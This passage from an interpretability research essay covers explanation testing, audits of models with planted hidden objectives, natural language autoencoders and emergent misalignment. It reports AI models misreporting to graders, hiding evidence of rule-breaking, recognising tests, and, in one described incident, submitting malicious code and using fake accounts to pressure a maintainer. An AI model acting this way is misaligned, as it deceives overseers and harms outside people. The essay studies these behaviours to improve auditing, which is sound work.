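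p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This test requires no retraining if the method studies an existing model.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against 100 random versions |
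|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers did better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | The final layers did clearly better |

A random network can do well at this because it still passes on information about which words are in the text. In the third test, the random versions kept the trained model's initial values for each token. These values alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered the figure to about 38%. The trained layers did contribute, but comparing the probe with guessing would have made their contribution look much larger.

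The paper calls random controls a low bar and proposes, more broadly, treating explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error on those questions. Researchers should report all explanations that tie for best, as well as how much the result changes with the data or the method's settings. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

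### Ways to choose

Adding more kinds of intervention can break a tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Consider three proposed circuits, each of which keeps only the named neurons and sets the rest to 0:

| Circuit | Reproduces normal behavior? | Output for input 0 with A set to 1 | Output for input 0 with B set to 1 |
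|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits have perfect faithfulness on normal inputs. Preferring smaller circuits would eliminate the only one that correctly predicts the effects of the interventions, and would leave the other two tied. Setting each neuron separately identifies the right circuit. In a large network, however, researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates, especially if a backup is active only in some contexts.

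Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have adapted several explanatory virtues, including simplicity, from the philosophy of science for interpretability. They also use a stricter definition of faithfulness than the one used to score circuits. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the model's internal states at each step, and not only its final outputs. This gives us a reason to reject all three accounts of the adding network, since none of its hidden neurons holds a sum of two numbers. But we still have to decide how to read a model's internal states, and with a sufficiently powerful alignment map we could find the missing sum in almost any of them.

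One response is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the model represents the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues worry that building linearity into the theory would rule out meaningful structure, and there is evidence that some concepts are not represented linearly. Linear maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either, since the three accounts of the adding network needed nothing more complicated than adding two neurons together.

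I think that testing on new inputs is the more useful requirement, because it penalizes a map for memorizing, whatever its form.

The low accuracy on unseen names revealed a flaw in a map that had looked perfect. New inputs can also show that a proposed algorithm is wrong. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that an abstraction can be valid on one set of inputs and fail on a larger one. If a network adds correctly up to 100 and answers "100" for anything larger, then "it adds" describes the network perfectly on small numbers but is false in general.

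Another response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The right amount of detail can also depend on the question. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy about a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson target, but saying it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. "Crimson" is still useful to someone who wants to know which target the bird saw.

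Once researchers have fixed the questions and the measure of error, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact. Two explanations of why a model refuses requests can both be correct only if they make the same predictions about every request and intervention that anyone cares about.

### From toy networks to refusal and deception

We can't tell from the counts in the XOR networks how many explanations a large model's refusals have. XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong account, whereas researchers can test an account of refusal on as many requests as they like. A language model also uses the same neurons for many tasks, and training the small networks on several tasks reduced the number of explanations. On the other hand, the number rose steeply with network size, and large models contain backup components. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks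 are toys, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

There are already signs of multiple correct explanations in work on refusal, where several different directions can control the behavior. Researchers could also repeat the search that found Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's 699 connections, this time excluding those connections. If they found a second circuit that worked equally well, they could look for interventions whose predicted effects differ between the two circuits, as with neurons A and B.

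The theorem about alignment maps is a smaller problem for this work than it may appear. A refusal direction is usually just the difference between two averages, which leaves little room to fit an arbitrary algorithm. The risk is greater for flexible tools, such as the small transformer that Hollinsworth and colleagues use as a lie detector. Even so, their result on denials of a hidden goal would easily hold up against a control that used a random network, because that network's activations would reflect only the text, which contained no clue.

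For refusal, the same model before it learned to refuse is a better control than a network with random weights, which is too easy a comparison because it doesn't refuse anything. If a supposed refusal mechanism looks just as convincing in the earlier model, the mechanism may only represent what the request is about.

Deception is where a tie between explanations could do the most harm. Consider two accounts of a coding agent that reports on its tests. On the honest account, it reports the actual result. On the strategic account, it does so only when the user is able to check:

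| Tests passed? | User can check? | Honest account | Strategic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Passed" | "Passed" |
| No | Yes | "Failed" | "Failed" |
| Yes | No | "Passed" | "Passed" |
| No | No | "Failed" | "Passed" |

The two accounts differ only in the last row. If every test scenario has a user who can check, both accounts fit the agent's reports perfectly, so a perfect score for the honest account is no evidence against the strategic one. To tell the accounts apart, researchers could include cases like the last row, or copy the agent's representation of whether the user can check from one run into another and see whether the report changes. They would also have to score both accounts with the same kind of alignment map, since a flexible enough map could make either fit.

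## Which methods find the causes of unwanted behavior?

An investigator can compare an honest and a strategic account of a coding agent's behavior only after thinking of both. Auditors of a new model often begin with one strange transcript or no known problem. They want to know what the model does wrong, what inside it leads to the behavior, and which part of its training is responsible. A method that answers one of these questions well can be useless for the others.

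Much of the evidence comes from models in which researchers planted a problem so that they could check whether an audit was right. Explanations of problems that nobody planted are harder to check but closer to what auditors need.

### A hidden objective and the documents behind it

The best-known planted problem is the hidden goal that Marks and others gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues also examined this goal with attribution graphs. The model's training documents described a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and the model learned to act on 47 of them. Some were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.

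*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people then audited the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can repeat an audit after learning the answer. Bricken and others therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can start each audit without knowing the answer.

These agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included the documents about the fictional study, but they failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the features were mostly an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. Agents also found the documents almost immediately with an ordinary search of the model's initial training text for a phrase such as "reward model".

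In new audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, autoencoders trained on generic text didn't reliably help the auditing agents, whether or not the agents could also search the training data. The autoencoders' features revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea connecting them. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents with only the initial training text, because they expected the problem to come from fine-tuning and mostly searched the fine-tuning data.

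Searching works well here because someone wrote documents that spell out the objective. In a real model's training data, such documents might be extremely rare, or the objective might not come from any particular documents.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger and more varied set of targets. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded test results as solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behavior they trained four models:

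- Two learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with as many ordinary ones. The other two learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the behavior appeared.
- The models often confessed when asked, so all four received further training. One model in each pair learned from rewritten answers that left out the confession. For the other, training also penalized the original confessions, which made it more secretive.

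The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in 12 of the 13 set-ups, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the behavior. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of target and set-up, more than 11,000 in all.

The most successful tools used only the target's text. One gives the target raw text to continue, outside the chat format. Another has it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the first words of its answer. These helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for them:

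| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or change activations included autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. These tools helped most on targets that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on the more secretive targets. No tool, whether or not it used activations, improved the rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the secretive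 models that had learned from conversations.

A correct reading of the model's internals often didn't lead to a correct audit. Some of the models that hard-coded test results had active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a useful clue. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the target was faking solutions. Steering toward honesty misled the agents, because steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have and the agents investigated those.

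Features did sometimes help. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16. The features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles succeeded 14 times on the same model, and two of the prompting tools succeeded 15 times.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model, so the results partly reflect its limits. Their targets may also be unusually easy to investigate, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model.

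The benchmark also favors prompting because an agent only has to name the behavior. It can succeed by getting the target to display the behavior, without learning why it occurs. None of the 13 set-ups included attribution graphs or another way of finding circuits. The results therefore count against the autoencoders and steering vectors tested, but they provide almost no evidence about the bottom-up view.

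### Turning an activation into text

An activation oracle needs a question, and an auditor may not know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from copies of the model under study:

1. The original model processes some text, and the researchers save an activation from one layer.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy, receives this activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it.
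3. The reconstructor, another modified copy, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation.

The score for a good description depends on how close the reconstruction comes:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

For example, if the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that is the average error, and the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. The reconstructor is trained directly to reduce the error. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards to descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

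A description can score well without being true or even readable. The team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave the verbalizer a readable style and a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised the scores to 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that the two copies had not developed a private code.

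### The same hidden objective, without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model with the hidden objective. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using the method succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

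In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the descriptions across the answer and found a reference to known biases of reward models. The tool helped agents see what the habits had in common, which the autoencoder features had not helped them do, but it didn't help them find many more habits.

The improvement is real, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of runs, and the test favored the method more than a real audit would. The team read activations from the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward model biases. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which the earlier rules had undervalued. That seems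 fair, but it moves the definition of success closer to what the new tool provides.

A more basic problem is that the verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it had also learned about the fictional study. When it mentions reward model biases, the information might come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Either would be a useful clue for an auditor, but only information from the activation would show what the model was representing as it answered. Researchers could check by giving activations from an ordinary Haiku model to the same verbalizer. If it still mentioned the biases, the activation was probably not the source.

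### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

Some claims in the descriptions are false. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighboring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim.

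The researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, which they could check directly. There is no equivalent way to check whether a model meant to mislead a grader. Because a verbalizer is a capable language model, it might infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. Probes and autoencoders are less able to produce made-up content, although people can still misread their results.

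An intervention can provide better evidence. The team gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that implied a reward for even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team took a description of the model's activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Steering with the difference between these activations produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behavior was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

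The opposite error is also possible, since some information may be hard to put into words. A model might be unable to describe the trigger of a planted backdoor even if a probe can detect it.

### Why narrow training can spread

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses features to explain emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from a narrow subject to unrelated ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

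The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations, then searched for the cause in four steps:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning, on prompts that tend to reveal the misbehavior.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the most promising increases.
3. They steered with each one, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten that most increased misalignment in the original GPT-4o.
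4. They checked that subtracting these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and read the texts that activate them most.

The strongest feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Several other features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during its initial training. A malicious or sarcastic character makes bad advice about cars more likely, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, including its other habits.

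The strongest feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the subjects tested. It was also noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the standard test for misalignment still gave a score of zero. That test detected a problem only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering the models with single features made them misaligned in up to 62% of answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that initial training is a likely source of the features, though finding related documents doesn't prove that those documents created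 them.

Wang and colleagues chose their ten features for their effect on misalignment, so finding that effect isn't surprising. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids part of this problem by extracting its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions reduced misalignment much more than removing random ones. This is better evidence that training uses something already in the model and that the persona isn't only a description of the result.

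But no single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behavior in any fine-tuned model. Steering with the strongest feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues say that studying circuits may be necessary to understand how the features interact with each other, the prompt and the answer.

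*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart instead of only moving the assistant toward a bad one. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires as each of its characters. If the assistant still became malicious, a shift toward a bad character would be enough to explain the change.

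Even so, this work connects a feature to a broad behavior. The same feature can raise or lower the behavior, and it predicted problems that a behavioral test missed. No circuit has yet done this for a behavior as broad. The feature explains why the effects of narrow training spread, but not how the model composes a particular malicious answer.

Wang and colleagues' result is less impressive as an audit, because they knew the behavior, had prompts that elicited it and could compare the model with an earlier version. But when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the strongest feature and three for sarcasm were still among the top 100, so an auditor who read those 100 labels might have noticed them without knowing about the misbehavior. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with autoencoders than with simpler representation engineering. This fits Google DeepMind's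 conclusion that autoencoders are better for discovery than for detecting something already known.

### Problems nobody planted

The clearest real success came from using a natural language autoencoder on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka in English and the model answered in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

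Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and then found such examples in the data. The descriptions had suggested this cause, but the team could confirm it without trusting them. A stronger confirmation would be to train the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops.

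Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In a test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first part of this account, showing that the model attended to both numbers but more strongly to the one it had computed itself. The researchers used a quick reading of whole activations to form a hypothesis, then tested it with a slower study of features and connections.

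In two cases from Claude Mythos Preview, the internal evidence concerned motive. In one, during training, the model used a macro although its instructions forbade this, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The transcript showed that the line was false, and descriptions of the model's internal state indicated that it was also representing a grader and a way to mislead it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article, describes a case in which the model gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the evidence, with a comment that made this look like routine tidying. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a verbalizer described the action as a way to avoid detection. The features and the verbalizer's description agree, but they are not fully independent because both come from the same model's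 activations.

Auditors also use the descriptions to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports signs of it on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model away from such awareness. But in a blackmail scenario, the descriptions revealed less awareness than the model's own writing did, because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The measure is much more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognizes one.

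### An attack on a real software project

In late July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 had been searching a simulated network for a protected piece of data, with real internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

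The diagnosis depends heavily on whether Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was a real person. If it didn't, the main failure was a mistaken belief about its situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

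This is good evidence that the written justification is not a reliable guide to the cause, and it comes entirely from behavior and written reasoning. At least two explanations remain possible. The model may represent the maintainer as real throughout and write an excuse, or it may consider whether the maintainer is real only when someone asks. Reading its activations could help distinguish these, provided investigators look before the model writes that the target is simulated. After that, the activations will contain the claim whether or not it affects anything. Investigators could also strengthen the representation of a real victim and see whether the model attacks less. If it attacked just as often, a mistaken belief that the victim is simulated would be a poor explanation.

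Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Internal evidence could also help here. Anthropic's steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 offer a way to test the two explanations, with the stricter control vectors from later work.

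In separate incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Believing that nothing was real would have been much more reasonable in those cases. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is independently investigating those incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees.

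### What a fair comparison would require

None of these studies shows which level of description is best for finding causes, because they tested the methods on different tasks. AuditBench asked agents to name a behavior, the hidden-objective audit looked for what connects many habits, and OpenAI's researchers started from a behavior they already knew. A fair comparison would give equally able investigators the same model, starting information, and time or computing power. It would test circuits, features, directions, text descriptions, ordinary prompting and data search, alone and in combination.

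Some results would change if the methods were compared at equal computing power. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading 50 activations takes 25,000 tokens, as many as an AuditBench agent could write in a whole investigation. Training the autoencoder takes much more computing power: for a 27-billion-parameter model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A developer can spread that computation over many audits, but an outside investigator with one incident to explain may not be able to.

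Some of the test models should have nothing wrong with them. Every AuditBench target has a planted behavior, and the agent is instructed to find one. An investigator that always reports a plausible problem can do well under those conditions but would raise false alarms in practice. Investigators should also choose their layers, prompts and steering strengths before seeing the target, unless the search for good settings counts toward their budget.

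The scoring should separate naming the behavior from finding its cause. To get credit for finding a cause inside the model, investigators would have to predict how changing it would affect the model's behavior on prompts they haven't seen. For a cause in the training data, they would have to predict how the model would behave after training without that data. Both tests could apply to prompting as well as interpretability, and a correct prediction based on transcripts would count as much as one based on a circuit.

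Planted problems will probably remain necessary, because their causes are known. But developers could also use old mistakes whose causes they have since confirmed, such as the mismatched translations that made Opus 4.6 suddenly respond in Russian. They could give the faulty version of the model to investigators who don't know the cause and see which methods lead them to the bad data. These faults are a better test than most planted behaviors because nobody designed them to be discoverable, although the collection would leave out every fault that no one has explained.
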